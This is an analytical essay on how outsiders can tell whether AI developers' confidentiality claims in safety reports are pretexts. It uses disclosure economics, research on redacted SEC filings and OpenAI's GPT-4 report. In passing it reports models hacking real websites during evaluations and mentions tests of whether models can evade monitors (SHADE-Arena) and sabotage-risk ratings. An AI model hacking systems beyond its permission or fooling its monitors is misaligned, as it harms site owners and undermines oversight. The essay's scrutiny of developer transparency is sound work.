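# Selective disclosure as a sign of pretextual confidentiality claims by AI developers

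## What AI developers withhold and the reasons they give

Selective disclosure means publishing some information on a subject while withholding other information on the same subject. Companies that train large AI models do this routinely in their safety reporting. They publish long documents on what a model can do, how they tested it and what safeguards are in place, but leave parts out, often on the grounds that the missing material would help competitors or attackers. A *confidentiality claim* is a developer's stated reason for not publishing a piece of information. Many of these claims are sound. A claim is a *pretext* when the stated reason is not the real one, as when a company cites trade secrets but is worried about bad press. Legislators, journalists and customers mostly can't read the withheld text, so they have to judge the claim from the pattern of what the developer did and did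 not publish.

### Where the safety evidence appears

Most of the public evidence is in four kinds of document. The most general is the safety framework, in which a developer describes ahead of time how it will manage risks as its models grow more capable. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and observed that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary. A framework contains plans and thresholds. Evidence about a particular model is in its system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

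Risk reports, in which developers argue how much catastrophic risk their models pose, are newer. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic went further than it does in the system cards for its Claude models. It assessed its security and other safeguards alongside the models, included models that only its own staff use, and gave an overall rating for each category of risk. It rated the risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". It published a successor in August.

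Outside evaluators write the remaining kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, publishes reviews of developers' own risk reports and summaries of its pre-release tests, such as the September 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5.5 listed in METR's *Updates*. For the reviews, it sometimes reads text that the public can't. Anthropic, for example, gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on sabotage risk (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from cases it noted, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

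The biggest gap in these documents concerns what happens inside the companies. Developers increasingly set their own models to work on writing training code, generating training data and running evaluations. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of what an outsider would want to know about this:

- how much of the company's computing goes to running internal models
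- how long those models work without a human steering them
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews
- whether anyone has tried hard to make a model fool its monitors

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but according to the paper, neither specifies which facts a developer must disclose.

Evaluators often get only black-box access, meaning they can send a model queries and read the answers, plus limited technical information that they frequently can't verify. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, noted that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. So an evaluator's report may lack detail because the developer told the evaluator little, and readers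 won't see a redaction where that information is missing.

### Four reasons for withholding

In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) explained that it had redacted text that would directly increase risks of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic used nearly the same sentence in its early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, though the April report omitted the word "directly". Under this policy, Anthropic itself weighs commercial sensitivity against public benefit, but it states no such test for misuse risks. The other reasons developers usually give are the security of their systems and their duties to other people.

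A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes care to keep secret. One example is how a developer divides its computing power between projects. Charnock and colleagues, in the paper on internal deployments, say that publishing the split could expose research strategy or alert rivals to a new training run well before release. They add that news of a large shift toward internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automated research, which makes the commercial reason partly a safety reason. A trade secret claim can be sound because disclosure would give rivals for free what the developer paid to learn, while the public may gain very little. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) supports this in one case. Anthropic had made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and labeled four of them "intellectual property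 protection". After reading all five, METR judged that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

**Information hazards.** An information hazard is a risk that publishing true information will help someone cause harm. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets past the classifier (a program that screens a model's traffic for dangerous requests) and gets the model to help with a biological weapon. Publishing the prompt would help others do the same. The case for secrecy is strong here because publication can't be undone and the victims would be people outside the company. But developers can also use this reason to withhold a lot of text. In the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic removed all of appendix 7.7, including its title, and left a section number with a footnote citing public safety, so readers can't tell what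 the appendix was about.

**Security of the developer's own systems.** The same report lists ten controls that protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. One control requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. Anthropic disclosed this control but redacted some of the detail. That is about what one would expect from an honest defender, since customers learn that the control exists and attackers don't learn how it works. This reason overlaps with the previous one, and labels blur the two. Anthropic marked one redaction in the Opus 4.6 report as made for "public safety reasons", and METR thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would be more accurate. The difference is small, but the shorter label omits that operational security also protects the company.

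**Duties to third parties, and legal privilege.** Some of the information a developer holds belongs partly to other people, such as customers' conversations, a supplier's terms under a non-disclosure agreement, and government work. Anthropic runs versions of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a security clearance. A developer that knew what those users asked its model could not lawfully publish it. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyer from forced disclosure. The standard example is a memo in which lawyers assess a company's liability after an accident. The rule exists because clients would stop asking lawyers frank questions if opponents could read the answers. Privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts, so a review by the company's lawyers is a weak reason for withholding what happened.

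These reasons do not include embarrassment, and a developer is unlikely ever to cite it to justify a redaction, but developers still have an incentive to avoid it. Charnock and colleagues list it beside intellectual property when they discuss internal use, noting that a developer that admits its models work with great autonomy or little oversight may attract public or regulatory scrutiny. Details of where in the pipeline a model works and how closely anyone watches it are both part of a proprietary workflow and a possible source of scandal. A developer can therefore use protecting its workflow as a pretext for avoiding scandal.

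### Pretext and the things that resemble it

Some bad confidentiality claims are honest mistakes rather than pretexts. A developer may sincerely believe that a passage would help an attacker when it is already in textbooks. Developers can also mislabel passages innocently. METR found that one of the four passages marked as intellectual property contained none but was commercially sensitive, so withholding it was defensible even though the label was wrong.

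An over-cautious claim names a real harm and gives it too much weight. METR thought that some information from one of the five passages could have been released with little harm to Anthropic. A more serious instance involves the August 2026 risk report. Before publishing it, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft omitted or over-redacted anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model's review objected to the full redaction of an incident that was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned, and argued that an abstracted version could have been published. A 24-minute review by a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent one, but the model had seen the material, and Anthropic published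 its criticism of the company. Readers still can't tell whether the full redaction came from excess caution or from something else.

Mixed motives make pretext harder to define, because a stated and an unstated reason may both have influenced the decision. A useful test is what the developer would have done if the stated reason had been its only one. If it would still have withheld the passage, the claim is genuine, even if withholding also spared it bad publicity. If it would have published the passage, the stated reason was not enough to explain the decision, and the claim is at least partly a pretext.

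Outsiders have the best chance of identifying mistaken confidentiality claims, since they can check whether the information is already public without knowing the developer's motives. This check can show that a claim is unsound, but not whether the developer believed it. Over-caution and pretext are harder to tell apart, and a single redaction will hardly ever be enough to do so, though a long series of decisions might be. An overly cautious developer should withhold flattering details about as readily as unflattering ones, whereas a developer using confidentiality as a pretext should mainly withhold embarrassing ones. Even this comparison is imperfect, because details of a failed safeguard can both embarrass the developer and help attackers, so a developer with honest reasons for secrecy will also withhold more bad news than good. Outsiders probably can't identify mixed motives at all, because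 the stated reason is real and will hold up when they check it. Only internal emails or testimony could show which motive decided the matter.

### Redactions, omissions and tests that nobody ran

A *redaction* is a passage that a developer has removed from a published document while marking the removal. Because the removals are marked, readers of the February report know that appendix 7.7 exists, where it sits and what reason Anthropic gave for redacting it, and they can count the redactions and dispute them.

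An *omission* is information left out of a document with nothing to mark its absence. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report is unusual in revealing a few, because METR privately asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and indicated where the answers had changed its assessment. Anthropic told METR that an automated scan of its training environments for tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of them, and that staff had then done a basic check by hand and found that these looked no more worrisome than the others. It also said that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than the published score. Neither fact was in the report. The second would have made the model look less dangerous and the experimenters less careful,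 so it is hard to say whose interest was served by leaving it out. The report's five redactions got an outside check, but METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to omit items like these.

Omissions tend to surface when somebody knows enough to ask. After Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites, a US congressman demanded details. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) lists questions the company had not fully answered, including which period, models and types of test the runs covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

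A developer may leave out a result because it never ran the test. Sometimes it says so. The inventory of models in Anthropic's February report has "Not evaluated" in the alignment column for models that customers have fine-tuned and for small models with narrow jobs. More often, the developer doesn't mention the missing test. The Next Web reported from the August document that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models to produce training feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Anthropic later said the February report missed this because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and in August the company revised its rating of the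 risk in February from very low to low. An outsider reading the report in March could not have told whether the company was hiding the gap or had never looked. Anthropic says it had never looked, and a company trying to hide the gap would have had little reason to disclose it a few months later.

### Judging a text one cannot read

People judging a confidentiality claim normally cannot see what it covers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) read the August document closely and called it a moderately positive update, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Neither he nor anyone else with only the public version can check that presumption. METR could check the redactions it read, but for anything outside the report it depended on what Anthropic chose to tell it.

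An outsider can still test a developer's secrecy claims in several ways. They can consider how likely a developer with nothing to hide would be to stay silent, and whether the stated reason fits what was withheld, a question prompted by OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. They can also check whether the developer publishes good results and withholds bad ones, whether the same information appears in another document, and whether the claim changes from one release or audience to the next. If the secrecy ends, they can check whether the timing matches the reason. Courts have rules for parties who reveal part of a confidential matter, and the record of hydraulic fracturing regulation shows what happened when people counted and challenged secrecy claims. Outside reviewers who can read the redacted text, and laws that limit what a developer may redact, provide a more direct check.

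## How much can be inferred from silence

Economic research on disclosure starts from the *unraveling* argument, in which buyers interpret silence as harshly as possible. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, credits it to work by Grossman and Hart in 1980 and to separate papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. A seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it for free, and the buyer knows that the seller knows. If the seller says nothing, the buyer reasons that a seller with good news would have spoken up, and lowers the offer. Sellers of middling quality then have a reason to speak, which makes the remaining silent ones look even worse.

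Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides from Stanford, illustrates the argument with student grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only students at 3.8 or above reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so an employer will assume 2.9 of anyone who says nothing, and everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing. When they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and students above that reveal their grades too. This continues until the only silent student is one with exactly 2.0, who has nothing to gain by revealing, so the employer can assume the lowest grade of anyone who stays silent.

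The argument is far too strong to apply directly to AI developers, because it would imply that every withheld test result is as bad as it could be. It holds only if several conditions are met at once. Disclosure must have no downside for the firm, and outsiders must be able to trust what the firm discloses. They must also know that the firm has the information and draw the right conclusion when it stays quiet, and the firm must care what they think. Confidentiality claims bear on the first condition, since a developer that makes one is asserting that disclosure has a downside.

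### How a cost of disclosure shelters bad news

Verrecchia added such a cost to the theory in 1983, a year after Jovanovic had done something similar. The usual example is a *proprietary cost*, which is what a firm loses to competitors by disclosing something. A firm of quality x now discloses only if x, minus the cost c, is at least as much as outsiders would assume of a silent firm. Smith writes the condition for the firm at the threshold T, which is exactly indifferent, as

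T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

The left side is what the threshold firm is worth after it pays the cost of disclosing. The right side is the average quality of all firms at or below the threshold, which is what outsiders assume of a firm that says nothing.

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the firms below T have an average quality of T/2. The condition T − c = T/2 then gives T = 2c, so a firm discloses only if its quality is above twice the cost. With a cost of 0.2, the silent firms are those below 0.4, and their average quality is 0.2. A firm at exactly 0.4 would be left with 0.2 after the cost of disclosing, the same as if it had stayed silent.

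| Cost of disclosure | Firms stay silent below | Average quality of silent firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (only the worst firm is silent) |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | every firm is silent | 0.5 |

In the bottom row, outsiders learn nothing from silence, because 0.5 is the average for all firms. So the larger the cost, the less they should infer from a firm's silence.

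Among the silent firms in the 0.2 row, those between 0.2 and 0.4 are better than outsiders believe, and only the cost of disclosure keeps them silent. Those below 0.2 are worse than outsiders believe and benefit from the misjudgment. Both groups can truthfully say that disclosure would be costly.

So far, every firm has faced the disclosure cost. Pretext becomes possible when only some firms face it and outsiders can't tell which. Suppose a quarter of firms face a cost of 0.2 and the rest face none. In equilibrium, outsiders assume that silent firms have an average quality of 0.1. Firms with the cost stay silent below 0.3, and firms without it stay silent below 0.1. Silent firms with the cost make up 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5% of all firms, and silent firms without it make up 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5%. Half of the silent firms therefore have nothing to protect except their reputation, but they can give the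 same reason for silence as the other half. If no firms had real secrets, the unraveling argument would apply in full and these firms would have to disclose.

The most important result for judging confidentiality claims is that when disclosure is believably costly, firms with bad news can hide among firms with genuine secrets. How well they can hide depends on how common genuine secrets are. In this uniform example, if a share q of all firms face the cost, the share of silent firms that do not face it is 1 − √q. When 64% of firms face the cost, one silent firm in five has no such cost. Firms in the model can also have mixed motives. When a quarter of firms face the cost, a sixth of the silent firms face it but have news so bad that they would have kept quiet anyway.

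### When outsiders don't know whether the information exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explains why managers might withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. Concern about competitors can't explain this silence. In Dye's account, outsiders can't be sure that the manager has the information, and a manager who doesn't have it can't prove that. Silence could mean bad news or no news, so outsiders value the firm somewhere in between, and a manager with bad news gets a better share price by staying silent than by disclosing it.

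In the same uniform example, suppose a quarter of firms have no information and disclosure is free. Informed firms stay silent if their quality is below one third. These silent informed firms make up a quarter of all firms, the same share as the uninformed. Their average quality is one sixth and that of the uninformed is one half, so outsiders assume that a silent firm's quality is one third. Smith proves that the threshold in Dye's model always lies below the overall average and rises as uninformed firms become more common. He also proves that, if quality follows a normal distribution, the chance that a firm discloses doesn't depend on how good outsiders expect it to be. A highly regarded firm hides results as often as a poorly regarded one, because each hides what falls well short of expectations. How much each developer withholds is therefore a poor guide to which has the safer models.

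The two models correspond fairly well to redactions and omissions. A marked redaction proves that the information exists, so a developer can justify withholding it only by claiming that publication would do harm. Smith makes the same point about redacted contracts that firms file, since managers know what the redacted text says. An omission leaves open whether there was anything to report, and Smith suggests that Dye's model fits research whose results arrive at unknown times, such as drug trials. The model also fits the omission of Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms from its February 2026 report. A developer can rule out the excuse that it had nothing to report by listing every test it ran, even if it withholds some of the results.

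### Hiding successes and hiding failures

In the threshold model, even a firm with a genuine disclosure cost publishes its best results and withholds its worst, because only the best are worth the cost of publishing. This result depends on the assumption that disclosure costs every firm the same amount, whatever it reveals. Smith warns against treating proprietary costs this way, since what a firm loses to rivals usually depends on what it discloses.

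When the cost of disclosure depends on the content, the two motives should lead firms to hide different things. A firm guarding against rivals should often hide its successes, which rivals would want to copy or move in on, while a firm hiding trouble hides its failures. Some successes are still worth announcing to rivals, and Smith sorts successes by asking whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. A report of strong demand for a product that several firms sell encourages the others to produce more, so the firm has a reason to keep it quiet. News that a firm has lowered its costs or made real technical progress may lead rivals to pull back, in which case publishing helps the firm both with investors and in its market. An AI developer has little reason to hide a high benchmark score but good reason to hide the training method that produced it.

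Verrecchia's second model helps test claims that disclosure would benefit rivals. Two firms choose how much to produce, and only one knows how strong demand will be. If it reveals strong demand, the other produces more and takes some of its sales. In the model, the informed firm still discloses everything, because the harm comes entirely from the rival's reaction, and news only a little better than outsiders assume provokes only a small reaction. With no fixed cost of disclosure, nothing stops the unraveling. Competitive harm that grows with how good the news is, then, is a weak reason for withholding bad results.

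Verrecchia notes that these predictions depend on whether firms compete on quantity or price and whether the private information concerns costs or demand. Some models imply that more competition leads to more disclosure, and others that it leads to less. Smith also cites a model by Wagenhofer in which the firm publishes only middling news, withholding results that would make it look bad or attract a rival. An outsider should therefore ask what a rival could do with the particular information, rather than assume that secrecy about a success is innocent or secrecy about a failure is suspicious.

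When a developer decided what to withhold is also a clue. Both authors find that firms would often prefer to commit to a disclosure policy before they see any results. If a firm has promised never to publish a certain kind of information, its silence reveals nothing about the latest result, because it would have stayed silent whatever the result was. A firm can choose what to disclose based on its results only if it decides after seeing them. A developer that wrote down what it would withhold before running its tests, and kept to it, can therefore answer a charge of pretext much better than one that decided test by test.

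Managers also forecast bad news more often than voluntary disclosure models can explain, according to a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candor or fear lawsuits if they stay silent. So a developer that publishes an embarrassing result in a system card may still be withholding something worse. It may have had to publish that result, or may have seen a benefit in appearing candid.

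### Redacted contracts and hidden business segments

Accounting researchers have tested these ideas on companies, which must file enough documents that a pattern can show up. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires listed companies to file their important contracts but lets them redact passages that would cause competitive harm if published and that are immaterial, meaning that a reasonable investor wouldn't need them. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, called the two conditions "inherently contradictory", since information that rivals could use to hurt a company will usually matter to its investors.

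Yoon and colleagues tested whether redacted passages were immaterial, using contracts filed between January 2007 and April 2019. According to *Redacted* (2023), an account from Yoon's business school, SMU Cox, they measured how quickly share prices reflected new information over the 253 trading days after each filing. Prices adjusted more slowly after redacted contracts than after unredacted ones. Insiders also traded significantly more of their own company's shares immediately after a redacted filing, which is hard to explain if the missing text didn't matter.

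Until 2019 a company had to ask the SEC for permission to redact. After a rule change removed that step, redactions became 23% more frequent and the increase in insider trading grew, but prices adjusted no more slowly than before. Profitable firms and firms that spent heavily on research were more likely to start redacting, as one would expect if many of the new redactions protected real secrets.

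The study is good evidence against the immateriality half of the companies' claim, but weaker evidence of pretext. Insiders bought as well as sold, so the hidden text was sometimes good news, and a company can have an honest competitive reason to hide something investors would like to know. Some of the slower price adjustment may also come from other differences between firms that redact and firms that don't.

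Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su used short selling as a sign of bad news that managers privately knew (*Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Short sellers profit when a share price falls, and they often know much of what managers know. The researchers took the level of short selling in each company and removed the part unrelated to bad news. The remainder predicted poor share returns and was associated with less buying by insiders and more accounts that the company later had to correct downwards.

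Companies with more of this unexplained short selling made more requests to redact in the following quarter, even with controls for competition in products and technology. The link was stronger where lawsuits were less likely, where chief executives held more equity incentives and where large investors monitored the firm less. The most useful result is that requests made when short selling was high preceded worse accounting and share performance, while those made when it was low preceded better performance. These results closely match the theory's opposite predictions, with one group of redactions apparently covering failures and the other covering successes.

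The researchers also give the example of Tesla, which lost $955 million over two quarters of 2017. In those quarters it made unusually many confidentiality requests, which allowed it to make almost 3,000 redactions. This fits the theory but proves little, since a company can have bad results and real secrets at the same time. The statistical result proves little about any one firm either, because it describes a tendency across many. The researchers had an independent sign of bad news at the time and a public record of how each company did afterwards, both of which observers of AI developers mostly lack.

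Researchers can rarely see what firms hid. For *Discretionary disclosure in financial reporting*, Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011) were able to, using the US Census Bureau's confidential data on individual plants. Large companies report their results by business segment and have some freedom in defining those segments. The researchers used industry codes to group each company's plants into "pseudo-segments", which approximate the businesses it ran. They then checked whether each pseudo-segment appeared in the company's published accounts or had been combined into a larger unit.

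The abstract of their 2009 working paper, also titled *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, reports that companies were more likely to fold a business into a larger unit when reporting it separately would have had higher proprietary costs or higher agency costs, which are the costs to managers of letting owners see how well they are running the firm. The researchers found both motives in companies that reported several segments, but no evidence of the agency motive in companies that reported just one. So even with the hidden data, they didn't find that one motive explained every case, and an outsider without the data should expect to have more trouble identifying the motive.

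A firm can withhold information by publishing a total without its breakdown, which leaves no redactions for readers to count. *Discretionary Disclosure of Proprietary Information in a Multisegment Firm*, a theoretical paper, suggests that firms do this because unraveling forces disclosure for the firm as a whole but not necessarily for each segment. An AI developer whose model performs badly on one kind of dangerous request could similarly publish an accurate average refusal rate across all kinds.

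### Updating on a pattern

An outsider can apply this to a particular developer with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is if the claim is a pretext than if it is genuine. The outsider starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely pretext was before looking at the pattern, and adjusts it by the ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of confidentiality claims are pretexts, and that some pattern, such as publishing good results and withholding bad ones, appears in 60% of pretexts and 10% of genuine claims. Out of 100 claims, 12 of the 20 pretexts and 8 of the 80 genuine claims would show the pattern. So 12 of the 20 claims with the pattern would be pretexts, which raises the probability of a pretext from 20% to 60%. Of the 80 claims without the pattern, 8 would be pretexts, so the probability for those falls to 10%.

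The table varies the prior and the share of genuine claims that show the pattern, while holding the share of pretexts that show it at 60%.

| Prior probability of pretext | Pattern in 40% of genuine claims (ratio 1.5) | Pattern in 30% (ratio 2) | Pattern in 10% (ratio 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 9.5% | 24% |
| 20% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% | 86% |

A strong pattern doesn't make pretext likely when the prior is low. With a 5% prior, even a likelihood ratio of 6 leaves about three chances in four that the claim is genuine. The result also depends heavily on how often honest firms produce the same pattern, which people who already suspect a company tend not to ask. If 30% of honest firms produce it instead of 10%, the probability of pretext for a 20% prior drops from 60% to 33%.

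Patterns can be combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if they are independent. Two independent patterns with a ratio of 6 each would raise a 20% prior to 90%. If the second pattern appears whenever the first does, it adds no evidence. A developer that redacts too much out of caution may well produce several suspicious-looking patterns from that one cause.

Gathering more observations helps more reliably than re-examining a single one. Verrecchia notes that outsiders probably can't observe a firm's disclosure threshold but could learn how often it discloses by watching it repeatedly.

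Nobody has measured how much more often pretextual confidentiality claims by AI developers come with selective disclosure than genuine ones do, so any ratio is a judgment, and it should depend on the reason the developer gives. Suppose a developer withholds its failures. A failed safeguard usually gives competitors little worth copying, so a developer protecting real trade secrets would seldom do this, and a ratio near 6 may be fair. The ratio should be lower for misuse claims, because failed safeguards do interest attackers. If 20 of 100 misuse claims are pretexts, and the pattern appears in 60% of the pretexts and 40% of the genuine claims, then 12 pretexts and 32 genuine claims will show it. An outsider who applied the trade secret ratio would put the chance of pretext at 60%, when it is 12 in 44, or about 27%.

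## Does the reason fit what is withheld? The GPT-4 technical report

Outsiders can often tell what kind of information a developer is withholding, and can then check whether the developer's reason fits it. A trade secret claim should cover information a competitor could use, and an information hazard claim should cover information an attacker could use. Outsiders need to check each withheld item separately, because a reason that holds for one may not hold for another. For each item, they work out who could use it and for what, and whether a less precise disclosure, such as a range, a rounded figure or a summary, would prevent most of the harm.

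For example, a developer can reasonably cite public safety for withholding the wording of a prompt that gets past its safety filter. That reason doesn't extend well to the number of such prompts the testers found, which would help an attacker little but give customers some idea of how strong the filter is.

The test requires only a list of the withheld items, the stated reason and enough technical knowledge to judge who could use each item. It can show that the reason doesn't justify the secrecy, but not that the developer is dishonest, because an overcautious developer can fail it just as easily. The GPT-4 technical report suits this test because it names the items OpenAI withheld and gives the same two reasons for all of them.

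### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a successor to the model behind ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company declined to give further details of:

- the architecture, meaning the model's internal design, and its size
- the hardware
- the training compute, which is the total number of calculations that training took
- how it built the dataset
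- the training method

The GPT-4 technical report's list of withheld details ends with "or similar", so readers can't tell exactly what it covers. The report gives "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as the reasons for withholding everything on the list.

Much of the report is about how well GPT-4 performed. The model scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where the best model from any other developer had scored 75.2%. OpenAI also published some poor results, such as 2 out of 5 on the AP English Literature exam. On safety, OpenAI described how more than 50 outside experts had looked for dangerous behavior, and it printed harmful answers from an early version. It also reported that the launch version complied with requests for disallowed content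 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

The report also describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI trained small models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is compute and a, b and c are constants, and extended the curve to GPT-4's scale. The prediction was accurate. OpenAI published the chart with the compute axis scaled so that GPT-4 equals 1, which let readers check the prediction without learning how many calculations any of the models took. This coarser disclosure also advertised OpenAI's engineering to customers and investors.

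OpenAI revealed a little about most of the withheld items. It disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human ratings of its answers. It also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public benchmark, had accidentally got into the training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results.

One redaction in the report fits its purpose much more closely than the five-item list does. OpenAI printed an exchange in which an early GPT-4 explained how to make a dangerous chemical, but removed the chemical's name and the steps, which an attacker could have used. Readers could still see that the early model had answered and the launch version had refused.

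### The five items and the two reasons

The table lists judgments of how well each reason fits each item. For now, "safety" means the risk that someone uses the information to cause harm directly.

| Withheld item | Competition | Safety | Possible coarser disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and model size | Strong. A rival could copy the design and skip failed experiments. | Weak. A description of GPT-4 doesn't let anyone run it. | Number of parameters (weights), rounded |
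| Hardware | Moderate for the number and layout of the chips, weak for the type | Weak | Type of chip and owner of the machines |
| Training compute | Moderate. It tells a rival roughly what to spend. | Weak. Few attackers could afford such a run. | A range |
| Dataset construction | Strong for the exact mix and filtering, weak for broad categories | Moderate for the details, weak for a summary | Total size and main types of source |
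| Training method | Strong for unpublished techniques | Moderate for details of the safeguards, weak for the rest | Name and purpose of each stage, most of which OpenAI gave |

Competition fits all five items at least moderately, whereas safety fits only the details of two. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research behind the moderate safety rating for datasets. Models are easier to trick in languages that are rare in their training data, so a published dataset would show attackers which languages to try. People who know how a developer filters its data can also write harmful documents that get through the filter. A statement that the data contained so many trillion words, mostly from websites, would help little with either attack.

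Rounding is a practical option. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a score sheet of what OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4, called for data size, compute and the number of chips to one significant figure, as in "4 trillion tokens" (words or parts of words). A rounded figure would remove nearly all the risk of misuse, but less of the competitive harm, because a rival mostly wants to know the rough scale.

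The items are also linked. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that even the approximate size of a dataset lets outsiders estimate the compute. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, and anyone who knows two of these numbers can estimate the third. A developer with a good reason to hide its compute therefore also has a reason to hide its dataset size, even though the size seems harmless alone. An outsider who judges each item separately can miss this and wrongly suspect a sound claim.

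OpenAI had a better safety argument for withholding details than misuse. The system card attached to the report describes "acceleration risk", the concern that competition between developers could lower safety standards and speed up AI development. Anything that helps a rival catch up might add to this risk, so the argument covers all five items. OpenAI said this concern was one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch. Expert forecasters it consulted suggested reducing the risk by waiting another six months and launching more quietly. OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, and the system card's section on acceleration doesn't mention withholding technical details as a way to reduce the risk.

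The argument that disclosure would fuel a race is hard to test by checking whether it fits what was withheld, because a developer worried about a race would withhold the same facts as one worried about its profits. To tell them apart, an outsider needs other evidence, such as what the company's staff said about the decision.

### Which reason came first

In interviews that week, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, ranked competition above safety as a reason for the secrecy. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reported for Fortune that Sutskever mainly attributed it to "a competitive environment", in which OpenAI didn't want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He said safety would become a reason for limiting such information in the future, when models were more capable. In Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on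 company's past approach to openly sharing research*, published by The Verge, he called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

Sutskever's safety argument is a good reason to withhold a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of weights or the type of chip. He told The Verge that it would soon be obvious to everyone that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise", because powerful models could do great harm. Zingg and colleagues explain that anyone with the weights can cheaply train away the safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. But OpenAI could have published all five items in rounded form and still kept GPT-4 on its own servers.

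OpenAI also planned to share further technical details with "additional third parties", who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Showing details to a few trusted people avoids most of the harm of publishing them, and a company with a hidden motive would have reason to avoid such advisers. But OpenAI gave no date, named no advisers and didn't promise to publish their advice, so readers of the report couldn't check whether it followed through. When Stanford scored GPT-4 in May 2024, OpenAI still hadn't disclosed the data size, compute or number of chips, and the scorers quoted the same sentence from the 2023 report to explain each gap.

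### The criticism and the reply

Silicon Republic (2023) reported a wave of criticism online. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contents of its training set in a 98-page paper. That was slightly unfair, but he also told Vincent that people can't judge where a model will fail without knowing what it learned from, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a business right to secrecy but thought it set a bad precedent, since outside researchers couldn't suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but that companies shouldn't make these decisions alone.

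The best reply to a charge of pretext is that OpenAI stated its commercial motive openly. The report listed competition first, and OpenAI's chief scientist then told two news outlets that competition mattered most. If, for illustration, developers were this open about a commercial motive in 10% of pretextual claims and 60% of genuine ones, the admission would lower an initial 20% suspicion of pretext to 4%.

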